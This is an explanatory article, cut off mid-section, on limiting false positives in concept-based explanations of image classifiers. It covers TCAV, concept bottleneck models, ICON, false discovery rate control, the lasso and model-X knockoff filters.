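# Using model knockoffs to limit false positives in concept-based explanations of image classifiers

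## What is a concept-based explanation, and what counts as a false positive in one?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a deep neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "zebra". The network computes the class from pixel values using millions of learned numbers, and a person cannot read the reasons for its decision from those numbers. A concept-based explanation lists, in ordinary words, the properties of an image that matter to the decision, such as stripes or a beard. A concept here is a property of an image that a person can name and that a number represents inside the model.

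Concept-based explanations sometimes list the wrong properties. In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network that correctly recognises a horse while the explanation attributes the prediction to the photograph's background. They call this a false positive. To limit such errors, they select concepts with the knockoff filter, a statistical procedure that bounds the expected proportion of selected concepts that are false positives. The usefulness of this bound depends on what "important" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

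### From image to concepts to class

One such classifier predicts gender from photographs of faces. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities. A professional labelling company marked each photograph for 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "Smiling", "Eyeglasses", "Wearing Lipstick", "No Beard" and "Male". Xu and colleagues use gender as the class and the other 39 attributes as concepts.

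The classifier has two parts. The concept extractor, written φ, is a neural network that turns an image x into a vector z = φ(x) of 39 numbers, one for each concept. The linear head multiplies each number by a learned coefficient and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = b + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \dots + \beta_{39} z_{39}$$

The classifier predicts "male" when the score is high and "female" when it is low. The label Y is the gender that CelebA records for a photograph, and the prediction Ŷ is the gender the classifier predicts for it.

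Because the head is linear, its coefficients can be read as a measure of how much each concept matters. If lipstick has a coefficient of −2 and an oval face one of 0.03, and both concepts are on the same scale, then lipstick affects the score far more than face shape does. Xu and colleagues object that noise and correlations among the concepts also affect the coefficients, so a concept with a large coefficient may not be important.

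### Where the concepts come from

The most direct source of concepts is human labelling. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use images with both class and concept labels to train concept bottleneck models (CBMs), classifiers in which every prediction passes through the concepts. A designer can train the extractor and the head separately, train the extractor first and then the head on its outputs, or train both together on a weighted sum of concept error and class error. The bottleneck caused little loss of accuracy in their tests. On knee X-rays, with 10 clinical concepts, a jointly trained CBM graded arthritis with a root mean square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, it misclassified 19.9 percent, against 17.5 percent for an ordinary network.

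The labels take the most work, since someone has to annotate every training image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists this as a drawback. It also describes a variant in which a language model writes the list of concepts and CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, provides the scores.

Concepts can also come from inside a network that nobody trained to use them. When a network processes an image, each layer produces a long vector of numbers, its activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect the activations for photographs that show a concept and for random photographs, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV). Their method, TCAV (testing with CAVs), measures how the class score reacts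 to a small step in that direction. For an image x and a class k, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

where a(x) stands for the activations, h_k for the class score as a function of them, and v for the CAV, scaled to length one. The TCAV score is the share of images of the class for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 for lipstick and "female" would mean that in nine out of ten photographs of women a small step towards lipstick raises the score for "female". Any set of pictures yields some CAV, even a random set. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its TCAV scores differ from 0.5.

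A post-hoc CBM uses such directions to add a bottleneck to a trained network. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) leave the network unchanged, learn a CAV for each concept from 50 pairs of images, and measure how far an image's activations extend along each CAV. A sparse linear head, one with few non-zero coefficients, predicts the class from these measurements, which serve as the concept values. When labelled examples are lacking, CLIP can turn a concept's name, such as "stripes", into a direction.

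How much this lowers accuracy depends on the list of concepts. With eight concepts on a dataset of skin lesions, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the scores rank malignant lesions above benign ones, fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. With 170 concepts on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70 to 52 percent. A hybrid version brings accuracy back to 68 percent by adding a second predictor that takes the activations directly, but the concepts don't describe what that predictor contributes.

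*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists other ways to find the directions. One takes the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Another, matrix factorisation, finds directions before they are named. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses multimodal language models to name them.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) needs no concept labels. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, pair an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code of latent variables, with a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training favours accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from a standard Gaussian distribution, in which the variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Xu and colleagues treat each latent variable as a concept, although strictly speaking it becomes one only when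 someone has recognised what it does. To name a variable, a person has to change its value step by step and watch how the decoder's image changes. In their images of coloured digits, one variable alters the width of the digit and another its colour.

### False positives, power and the false discovery rate

To choose concepts by a statistical test, an analyst tests the null hypothesis that a concept is not important, separately for each concept, and lists the concepts for which the hypothesis is rejected. A concept for which the null hypothesis is true is a null concept, and selecting it is a false positive. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) defines the significance level, often 5 percent, as the maximum probability that a test rejects a true null hypothesis, and power as the probability that it rejects a false one. For a whole list, power means the expected share of the important concepts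 that the procedure selects. A concept left off the list may still be important, because failing to reject a null hypothesis does not prove it true.

Testing many concepts can make a false positive likely even if the risk in each test is only 5 percent. Suppose there are 40 candidate concepts, of which 10 are important and 30 are null, and each test has a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. On average, the tests select 10 × 0.8 = 8 important concepts and 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 null ones, so 1.5 of the 9.5 selections are false positives. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent.

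This last figure is the family-wise error rate, the probability that a procedure makes one or more false selections. The simplest way to limit it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 concepts, a 5 percent level becomes 0.125 percent for each test. This would keep the chance of any false positive below 5 percent, but many important concepts would also miss the stricter threshold. Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction in TCAV with the number of hypotheses set at two, so the correction does not become stricter as an analyst tests more concepts.

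Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient target. In many problems, they argued, a few errors do little harm if most of the list is right, and the thing to limit is the proportion of errors among the selections. Write Ŝ for the set of selected concepts and H₀ for the set of null concepts. The false discovery rate (FDR) is

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat{S} \cap H_0|}{\max(1, |\hat{S}|)}\right]$$

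The numerator is the number of null concepts on the list, and the denominator is the total number of concepts on it. Taking the maximum with 1 makes the fraction zero when the list is empty. The 𝔼 is the average over repetitions. In the example with 40 concepts, the FDR is about 15 percent, slightly less than 1.5 divided by 9.5, because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages.

If every concept is null, any selection makes the fraction of selected concepts that are null equal to 1, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the FDR can be much lower, so controlling it instead can give more power. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments. They found three significant differences with a Bonferroni correction at 5 percent, and four with their own procedure, which held the FDR at 5 percent. The fourth was the reduction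 in mortality.

The FDR is an average over many repetitions of the procedure, each with a fresh sample of data, so it does not give the proportion of false positives in any one list. In the 40-concept example, about one run in five produces no false positives, and nearly as many produce three or more. Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred to bound the proportion in every run, but they explain that this is impossible because if all the hypotheses are null and the procedure rejects even one, the proportion is 1. The analyst cannot calculate the proportion after a run either, since that would require knowing which concepts are null.

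*An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (2021) gives an extreme case in which a procedure selects nothing in half of the runs and returns lists that are 20 percent false in the other half, so its FDR is exactly 10 percent. *FDR control with adaptive procedures and FDR monotonicity* (2009) gives a less contrived example from simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, where a procedure with an FDR of about 5 percent returned lists that were more than 5 percent false in close to half of the runs. So a reader who is given ten concepts "at an FDR of 10 percent" cannot conclude that at most one of them is wrong.

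### Three meanings of "important"

These error rates require each concept to be either null or important. Whether a concept is null depends on what it is supposed to be important for.

A concept's importance can be defined relative to the label Y. Lipstick, for example, is important if it helps predict a person's recorded gender even when the other 38 concepts are known. The null hypothesis is conditional independence, meaning that the concept provides no further information about Y given the other concepts. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) defines importance this way for the version of the knockoff filter that Xu and colleagues later applied to image concepts. The definition involves the photographs, their labels and the extractor that measures the concepts, but not the classifier's prediction.

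Importance for the prediction replaces Y with Ŷ. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, base their tests on this version and distinguish marginal from conditional importance. Pictures of dogs often contain sticks, so the concept "stick" may be associated with the prediction "dog". Once "tail" and "paws" are accounted for, "stick" may add no information about the prediction, which makes it marginally important but conditionally null. If the head is linear and no concept is an exact function of the others, a concept is conditionally null for the head's prediction exactly when its coefficient is zero, so no test is needed.

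A concept is important under intervention if changing it changes Ŷ. This is easy to test in a CBM. Koh and colleagues overwrite a concept value inside the model, such as the one for bone spurs, and check whether the predicted arthritis grade changes. They stress that this differs from changing the concept in reality. For example, swelling might accompany arthritis closely enough to help predict it, but inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis.

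A false positive under one of these meanings can be a correct selection under another. Suppose neckties help to tell men from women in CelebA even given every other concept, but a classifier ignores them. Listing neckties in an explanation is then correct for Y but a false positive for Ŷ. Or suppose the classifier relies on jaw shape, which is not among the 39 concepts, and men with a certain jaw tend to grow goatees. Goatees then carry information about Ŷ that the other concepts lack, even though painting a goatee onto a photograph would not change Ŷ.

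The mismatch can also hide a concept that matters. Liu and colleagues found that "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup" correlate strongly. If the two always coincided, each would be null given the other, for both the label and the prediction, even if changing either one would change the head's output.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, generated artificial images and outcomes from a causal model with 100 concepts, so that they could intervene on the concepts and measure the effect on the layers of trained networks. Only 15 concepts had any effect. Three of the other 85 influenced the outcome Y but not the image, so a test against Y could correctly select them even though changing them could not affect the network.

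## Why do explanations credit concepts that the classifier does not use?

Rane and colleagues used this simulation to measure how much importance common methods give to the 85 concepts that cannot affect the network. One method, the linear probe, is a linear model that predicts a concept from the activations of one layer. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the concept's importance score. Of the 85 concepts, 60 correlated with one of the 15 that do affect the network, and 22 were independent of everything else. The probe gave 8 to 12 times as much importance to concepts with a correlation of 0.6 as to independent ones.

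Several other mechanisms produce the same kind of error, and a method that guards against one of them may leave the rest in place.

### Correlation with a concept the classifier uses

In CelebA, beards and neckties appear almost only in photographs of men, and CAVs for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction. Rane and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving a generative model's activations towards "necktie" also added facial hair such as a moustache.

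TCAV can turn a small overlap between concept directions into a large error. Suppose a layer has two activations, where the first responds to beards and the second to neckties. The score for "male" rises by 2 for each unit of the first and does not depend on the second, so the gradient is (2, 0) for every image. If neckties and beards often appear together in the concept photographs, the CAV for "necktie" might be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2 for every image. Because this is positive, "necktie" gets a TCAV score of 1, the same as "beard". Even a CAV of (0.1, 0.995) would get a score of 1, because TCAV counts how many images have a positive sensitivity and ignores how large it is.

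Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call one concept's CAV entangled with a second concept if images that show the second concept lie further along the CAV than images that do not. The first concept's TCAV score then includes the effect of the second. They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any scores. They also found that the choice of images without a concept can change what its CAV represents.

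Kim and colleagues had already noticed that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, give CAVs that are far from orthogonal. They considered this natural and made use of it, for example by training a CAV to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. To test their scores against an approximately known answer, they trained networks on photographs with the class name, such as "cab" or "cucumber", written at the bottom, and used accuracy on photographs without captions to judge whether a network relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the result. For the caption CAVs, however, they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, which broke the link between caption and picture. Ordinary photographs of neckties do not break the link between neckties and beards.

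*Probing the Probes* (2025) found that CAVs often separate images with and without a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it, so high accuracy does not guarantee that a CAV captures only the concept. Computing the direction differently does not always help. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses pattern-based CAVs, an alternative to the linear classifier. If an unwanted feature correlates with the concepts that determine the class, a pattern-based CAV for that feature can point towards a mixture of the feature and those concepts.

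### Correlation with the outcome in the auditing data

Analysts often compute explanations on images that were not used to train the classifier, and these images can contain correlations that the training data lacked. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia from cloudy areas in chest X-rays. A hospital audits the model on its own X-rays, where a marker in the corner of the image happens to accompany pneumonia. The marker then correlates with the model's predictions, although adding or removing it would not change them.

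Rane and colleagues tested this mechanism on photographs of skin lesions. They trained a network on images without one artifact, the visible lens of a microscope. They then inserted artificial lenses into 10 to 90 percent of the melanoma images in nine auditing sets, so the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94 across the sets. They scored the importance of nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. As the correlation rose, the linear probe's score for the lens grew to as much as 12 percent of the total. Two CAV methods gave the lens high scores throughout.

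In a second test, the network had learned to use the lens to some extent, and the new artifact was a timestamp that appeared in no training image. In the auditing data, the timestamp was correlated with the lens, with coefficients from 0.32 to 0.95. The original TCAV method gave the timestamp between 0.5 and 11 percent of the importance, and this share changed sharply between similar auditing sets.

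Both tests assume that an artifact absent from training has a true importance of zero in the last layers. The assumption is plausible, but an unfamiliar object can change a network's output even if the network never learned to use it.

Janizek and colleagues obtained better results with CAVs in visual concept ranking, a method for large multimodal models, which take images and text and produce text. CLIP scores each image for each concept, a regression finds the concept's direction in the model's activations, and the average directional derivative along that direction measures the concept's importance. They trained models on artificial images in which one feature, such as a shape or colour, had a correlation of −0.8 with the class, then reversed the sign of the correlation in the auditing data. Visual concept ranking identified the correct sign of the feature's effect in 92 percent of 60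 trials, compared with 18 percent for a method that used only correlations between CLIP's scores and the model's outputs.

These models did depend on the feature, so the trials show that gradients can recover the direction of a real effect. The trials did not test whether gradients would give a feature with no effect a score near zero, which the CAV methods failed to do in the lens test.

### Information that a layer holds but the decision does not use

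A probe can also correctly detect a concept in a layer when the classifier's decision hardly depends on that concept. The simulated images contained 13 concepts that were visible but had nothing to do with the outcome. Rane and colleagues measured the true importance of each concept by varying it in the causal model and recording how much of a layer's variance this produced. The 13 concepts accounted for 72 to 84 percent of the total importance two layers before the output, but only 1 to 2 percent at the output.

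One way to check whether a network uses such information is to remove it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models, with properties such as a word's part of speech. If w is the direction a probe has found for a property, the simplest version replaces the activations h with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Often the predictions stayed the same even though a probe could read the property easily.

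The test works only if it removes the property and nothing else. If the direction for "necktie" is partly a direction for "beard", removing it also removes some information about beards, and the prediction may change for that reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this test with activation patching, which checks whether the information a probe has identified is enough to produce the behaviour.

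### How ICON divides the credit

Rane and colleagues propose ICON (Independent Canonical concepts) to reduce these errors. ICON explains the activations from all the concepts together, whereas a probe predicts one concept from the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) similarly reverses probes for language models and notes that neuroscientists have long used this approach, which they call encoding.

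The analyst supplies a list of concepts and adds the outcome Y to it. Partial least squares then finds the weighted sum of the listed variables and the weighted sum of the activations that have the largest covariance. It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search on the remainder until a new pair would add less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance. The resulting sums of activations are uncorrelated, so their variances can be added without double counting.

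For each of these sums, ICON enters the variables into a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each variable gets credit only for the variance it adds to what the earlier ones explained. Write ΔSS for this added variance, H for the layer's activations, and γ for the coefficients that convert a sum back into the original activations. The importance of concept k is

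$$\text{Imp}(c_k) = \sum_i \frac{\lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2 \, \Delta SS_{i,k}}{\text{Var}(H)}$$

where i runs over the sums. The importances of all variables, plus an unexplained share, add up to 1.

Suppose a layer's activations track beards exactly, and beards and neckties have a correlation of 0.6. A regression on neckties alone would explain 0.6² = 36 percent of the variance in the activations. ICON enters "beard" first because it has the larger weight. "Beard" explains all the variance, so "necktie" gets zero credit.

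In the simulation, Rane and colleagues found that raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 multiplied ICON's score for concepts without any effect by only 1.0 to 1.2. They also compared each method's shares of importance with the true shares. ICON placed 22 percent of the total importance on the wrong variables one layer before the output and 34 percent two layers before it, compared with 39 and 52 percent for the best alternative. At the output, partial R², which credits a concept with the variance that only it can explain, did slightly better than ICON.

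In the skin lesion tests, ICON's scores for the lens and the timestamp were both below 1 percent when the network had not learned to use them. ICON's output score for the lens rose with the network's reliance on the lens, from about 0 to 43 percent as the share of melanoma training images with a lens rose from 0 to 90 percent.

The study also covers brain scans, where the true importance of each concept is unknown. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60 percent accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking did not correlate, accuracy fell to 53 percent, close to chance. For a network that estimates age, the probe ranked employment status second, after age, while ICON gave it a score of 0.000. A separate conditional independence test found no significant link between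 employment status and the prediction, given age and seven other concepts.

ICON's low rate of false credit comes partly from a convention. When two variables share variance, the data alone cannot determine which should get credit for it, and ICON assigns it to the one with the larger weight. A concept that the network uses can therefore lose credit to a stronger correlate. In the test of real reliance on the lens, the correlation between lens and melanoma in the auditing data was only 0.30. At 0.94, the same rule could give the melanoma label the credit for a real shortcut.

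The method also assumes that activations depend linearly on the concepts. If a layer encodes a concept nonlinearly, part of that concept's influence is counted as unexplained, as is the influence of any concept missing from the list. The unexplained share was about 80 percent or more in the hidden layers of the skin lesion networks. ICON also produces scores without an error rate, so analysts have no threshold for separating important concepts from unimportant ones. Rane and colleagues recommend checking its results with targeted tests.

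### Random reference images and TCAV's significance test

A CAV depends on which random photographs represent the absence of the concept. An analyst might get a TCAV score of 0.7 with one set of photographs and 0.5 with another, and so reach different conclusions about the same network.

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied how this variation depends on the number of random images, N. They proved that, with the concept images fixed and under mild conditions, the CAV approaches a limit as N grows, with a variance proportional to 1/N. Experiments with 10 to 300 random examples confirmed this pattern for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text.

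The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, often falls at first and then levels off, however many random images the analyst adds. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. Tiny changes in the CAV can switch the sign of that sensitivity, and the score depends only on the signs. Averaging over s independent runs reduces the variance to 1/s of that of a single run. For a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs with a modest number of random images each.

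The significance test of Kim and colleagues already uses such repeated runs. It compares the scores with 0.5, which is about what a concept without a consistent effect should score. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" scored high for the class "zebra", but the test rejected its CAVs. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

Testing over many runs protects against a direction that is mostly noise, but not against correlated concepts, because a CAV for "necktie" that leans towards beards will do so in every run. More runs make such an error look more certain. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is a highly significant departure from 0.5. Every run also uses the same concept photographs, so any peculiarity they share recurs each time. Nicolson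 and colleagues describe a version of the test that compares a concept's scores with those of random vectors.

### Small weights in sparse regressions

Some explanations select concepts with the lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients exactly to zero. For outcomes y and a table of concept values X, it chooses the coefficients b that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Xb \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|$$

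where a larger λ leaves fewer non-zero coefficients. It is tempting to read every non-zero coefficient as a sign of importance.

Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) showed in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* that this fails even under favourable conditions. They simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables, of which 200 had strong effects and 800 had none. As they lowered λ, the lasso selected on average only about 32 of the 200 real effects before the first irrelevant variable. By the time it had found all 200, an average of 15 percent of its selections were false. The data contained enough information to do better, since ranking the variables by ordinary least-squares coefficients put the 200 real effects first practically every time.

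The penalty causes this because it shrinks large coefficients as well as small ones. A variable with a true coefficient of 4 might get an estimate of 3, and the rest of its effect remains in the errors of the regression, where it acts like additional noise. With 200 such variables, there is enough of this noise that some irrelevant variables match it by chance and get non-zero coefficients. Su and colleagues proved that when a fixed share of the variables has real effects, no choice of λ can make both the share of false selections and the share of missed effects arbitrarily small.

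Image datasets usually have many more images than concepts, which makes the problem easier than in this simulation, but false selections still occur. Xu and colleagues applied a lasso-type logistic regression to artificial labels computed from image concepts, and its false discovery rate exceeded their 10 percent target in most settings. The rate was highest when λ was small.

What counts as a false positive in such a selection depends on how the regression is used. If it only approximates another classifier, the selection may include concepts that the classifier does not use. If it is the linear head of a concept bottleneck model, every concept with a non-zero coefficient affects the prediction, even if only slightly, so a selected concept can be a false positive only with respect to the label Y.

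### Many concepts at once

Janizek and colleagues test the 20,000 most common English words, plus medical terms, as candidate concepts to find dependencies that nobody thought to look for. If none of 20,000 concepts mattered, tests at the 5 percent level would still select about 1,000 of them. The researchers therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold for each concept to 0.00025 percent.

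This kind of correction works only if the individual p-values are valid. Janizek and colleagues calculate theirs by repeatedly resampling the same images and applying a t-test to the scores. Taking more resamples lowers the p-values without adding new images, so the strict threshold offers less protection than it appears to. The researchers treat the selected concepts as hypotheses and check them by editing images.

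The correction also doesn't account for correlation between concepts, and a longer list gives a method more correlated concepts to credit by mistake. When Rane and colleagues increased the number of candidates in their simulation from 5 to 100, ICON still misplaced about 20 percent of importance one layer before the output. For the other methods, that share rose to between 40 and 85 percent.

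## How does the knockoff filter limit the share of false discoveries?

The knockoff filter compares each candidate variable with a synthetic copy, called its knockoff, and does not need p-values. Each knockoff is made without using the outcome and has the same correlations with the other variables as its original. A regression on the originals and knockoffs together then measures the importance of each. An irrelevant original scores higher than its knockoff about as often as it scores lower. The number of knockoffs that score much higher than their originals therefore indicates how many irrelevant originals score much higher than their knockoffs.

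Avoiding p-values is useful because the usual ones can be badly wrong. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with 500 observations and 200 variables. A variable with no effect should have a p-value below 0.05 in 5 percent of runs, but this happened in 17 to 19 percent of them.

### The original filter for linear models

Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, designed the filter for the linear model

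$$y = X\beta + \text{noise}$$

where X is a table with n observations in rows and p variables in columns, and the noise is Gaussian. Variable j is null if its coefficient β_j is zero. This version is now called fixed-X, because it treats the table as a set of fixed numbers and only the noise as random. In its basic form it needs at least twice as many observations as variables.

Scale every column to length one and write Σ for XᵀX, which holds the correlations if the columns are centred. The table of knockoffs, X̃, must satisfy

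$$\tilde X^\top \tilde X = \Sigma, \qquad X^\top \tilde X = \Sigma - \text{diag}(s)$$

where s is a list of p non-negative numbers. The first equation gives the knockoffs the same correlations with each other as the originals have. The second makes the knockoff of "necktie" correlate with "beard" exactly as "necktie" itself does. Only the correlation between a variable and its own knockoff may differ, and it equals 1 − s_j.

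Shuffling the rows of the table and using the shuffled columns as copies does not produce valid knockoffs, because it keeps the correlations among the copies but destroys those between copies and originals. Barber and Candès tested shuffled copies on 300 observations of 100 variables, 30 of which had real effects, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two variables. The null variables correlated with the 30 real ones, so many of them entered the lasso early. The shuffled copies had no such correlation and entered late, which made the null originals look important. At a target of 20 percent, the false discovery rate was 45.6 percent with shuffled copies and 12.3 percent with knockoffs.

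In another simulation, with 3,000 observations of 1,000 variables and 30 real effects, the filter found 61.5 percent of the effects at a false discovery rate of 15 percent. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which doesn't guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate for this kind of data, found 48.9 percent at a rate of 18.7 percent. A stricter version that does guarantee a limit found only 19.1 percent.

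### From a model of the outcome to a model of the variables

The fixed-X guarantee assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of concepts plus Gaussian noise, so it does not cover class labels. Candès and colleagues removed the linear model in a version called model-X, which instead requires the analyst to know the joint distribution of the variables X₁, …, X_p. The outcome Y may depend on these variables in any way, and there may be more variables than observations.

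This exchange makes sense when there are many observations without outcomes. For example, a concept extractor can produce concept values for any number of unlabelled photographs, and these values show how the concepts vary together.

Without coefficients, the null hypothesis needs a different form. It becomes conditional independence:

$$H_j:\quad Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$$

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the variables except the j-th. In a logistic regression model, this hypothesis is true exactly when the coefficient of X_j is zero, provided that no variable is perfectly predictable from the others.

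Model-X knockoffs must meet two conditions. The first is that swapping any set S of variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged:

$$(X, \tilde X)_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X)$$

The symbol in the middle means "has the same distribution as". With three variables and S = {2, 3}, the list (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃) must have the same distribution as (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃). Someone who saw only these six columns, without the outcome, could not tell which of X₂ and X̃₂ was the original. Statisticians call this property exchangeability.

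The second condition is that the knockoffs tell nothing about the outcome beyond what the originals tell:

$$\tilde X \perp Y \mid X$$

This holds automatically if the analyst makes the knockoffs without looking at Y.

### Making knockoffs for Gaussian variables

If the variables are independent of each other, a fresh draw from the same distribution will do as a knockoff. Correlated variables take more work. For Gaussian variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation matrix Σ, Candès and colleagues give the originals and knockoffs together the covariance matrix

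$$G = \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - \text{diag}(s) \\ \Sigma - \text{diag}(s) & \Sigma \end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping a variable with its knockoff leaves G as it was, and a Gaussian distribution depends only on its mean and covariance, so the first condition holds exactly. To make the knockoffs of an observed row X, the analyst draws from a Gaussian distribution with

$$\text{mean} = X - X\Sigma^{-1}\text{diag}(s), \qquad \text{covariance} = 2\,\text{diag}(s) - \text{diag}(s)\,\Sigma^{-1}\text{diag}(s)$$

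The analyst chooses s. Setting s = 0 satisfies both conditions, but it makes every knockoff identical to its original, so comparing them can never identify a relevant variable. Larger values make knockoffs less like their originals and usually increase power, but s can't be so large that G is no longer a valid covariance matrix. The equicorrelated construction sets every entry of s to the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. A second construction solves an optimisation problem called a semidefinite program to minimise the sum of the correlations between variables and their own knockoffs.

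Take two concepts, "beard" (x₁) and "necktie" (x₂), with a correlation of 0.6. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 0.4, so s = 0.8 for both, and the formulas give

$$\tilde x_1 = -0.25\,x_1 + 0.75\,x_2 + e, \qquad \tilde x_2 = 0.75\,x_1 - 0.25\,x_2 + e$$

where e is Gaussian noise with variance 0.6. The knockoff of "beard" has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with "necktie", just like "beard" itself. Its correlation with "beard" is only 0.2.

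This choice of s can make the filter lose power. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x̃₁ − x̃₂ = x₂ − x₁. If the label depended only on the difference between the two concepts, the two knockoffs would predict it as well as the originals, and no regression could distinguish the originals from the knockoffs. *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (2020) identifies this as a general weakness of the semidefinite construction, which also gives s = 0.8 for these two concepts. A variable can have a low correlation with its own knockoff and still be computable from the other variables and the knockoffs together. A slightly smaller s breaks the exact relation, but the filter still loses power if the relation nearly holds.

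For variables that are not Gaussian, Candès and colleagues describe an exact method that makes the knockoffs one at a time. It draws the knockoff of each variable X_j from the distribution of X_j given all the other original variables and the knockoffs made so far. These distributions are often too hard to compute, so analysts use approximate knockoffs, and the guarantee then no longer holds exactly.

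### Comparing each variable with its knockoff

The next step is a regression on the table of originals and knockoffs side by side, with 2p columns. The analyst fits the lasso to this table and computes the knockoff statistic for each variable:

$$W_j = |\hat b_j| - |\hat b_{j+p}|$$

Here b̂_j is the coefficient of the original variable and b̂_{j+p} that of its knockoff. If "lipstick" gets a coefficient of −0.9 and its knockoff gets 0.1, then W = 0.8. A large positive W is evidence that the variable matters. If the lasso sets both coefficients to zero, W is zero and the filter never selects the variable.

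The analyst may use other measures of importance, such as those from random forests, which average many decision trees. The analyst may also tune the lasso's penalty λ on the data. The only requirement is that swapping a variable with its knockoff reverses the sign of its W and leaves every other W unchanged. Any method that treats originals and knockoffs alike meets this requirement.

A poor importance measure lowers power, but the guarantee on false discoveries still holds. Suppose two concepts are each present independently with probability one half, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is present. Together they determine the label, and neither is null. A linear regression would still give both a coefficient near zero, so the filter with a lasso statistic would probably miss them.

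The filter fits one regression with twice the usual number of columns. Unlike the filter, the conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues propose in the same paper, produces p-values, but it has to recompute its statistic many times for every variable.

### Why the sign is a coin flip for a null variable

Suppose "necktie" is null for the label and we swap its column with its knockoff's column. The first condition ensures that the 78 columns have the same joint distribution after the swap. Under the second condition, the label depends only on the originals, and because "necktie" is null, the label does not depend on it once the other originals are known. The swap therefore also leaves the relation between the columns and the label unchanged.

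So the data have the same distribution before and after the swap, and so do the statistics computed from them. But the swap reverses the sign of W for "necktie", so a value of +0.3 is as likely as −0.3. The same argument works for any set of null concepts swapped together. Therefore, given the magnitudes of all the statistics, the signs of the null ones are independent of each other and equally likely to be positive or negative.

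The second step of this argument fails for an important concept because the label depends on that concept's value, so the concept's W tends to be positive.

The coin flips let the analyst estimate the proportion of false selections without knowing which concepts are null. If the filter selects every concept with W ≥ t, the false selections are the null concepts in that group. On average, the same number of null concepts have W ≤ −t. The analyst can count all concepts with W ≤ −t, and this count is at least as large as the number of null concepts among them. Dividing the count by the number of selected concepts therefore gives an estimate of the false proportion that is, if anything, too high on average.

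### The threshold rule

Write N⁺(t) for the number of variables with W of at least t, and N⁻(t) for the number with W of −t or less. For a target rate q, the filter uses the threshold

$$\tau = \text{the smallest } t > 0 \text{ for which } \frac{1 + N^-(t)}{N^+(t)} \le q$$

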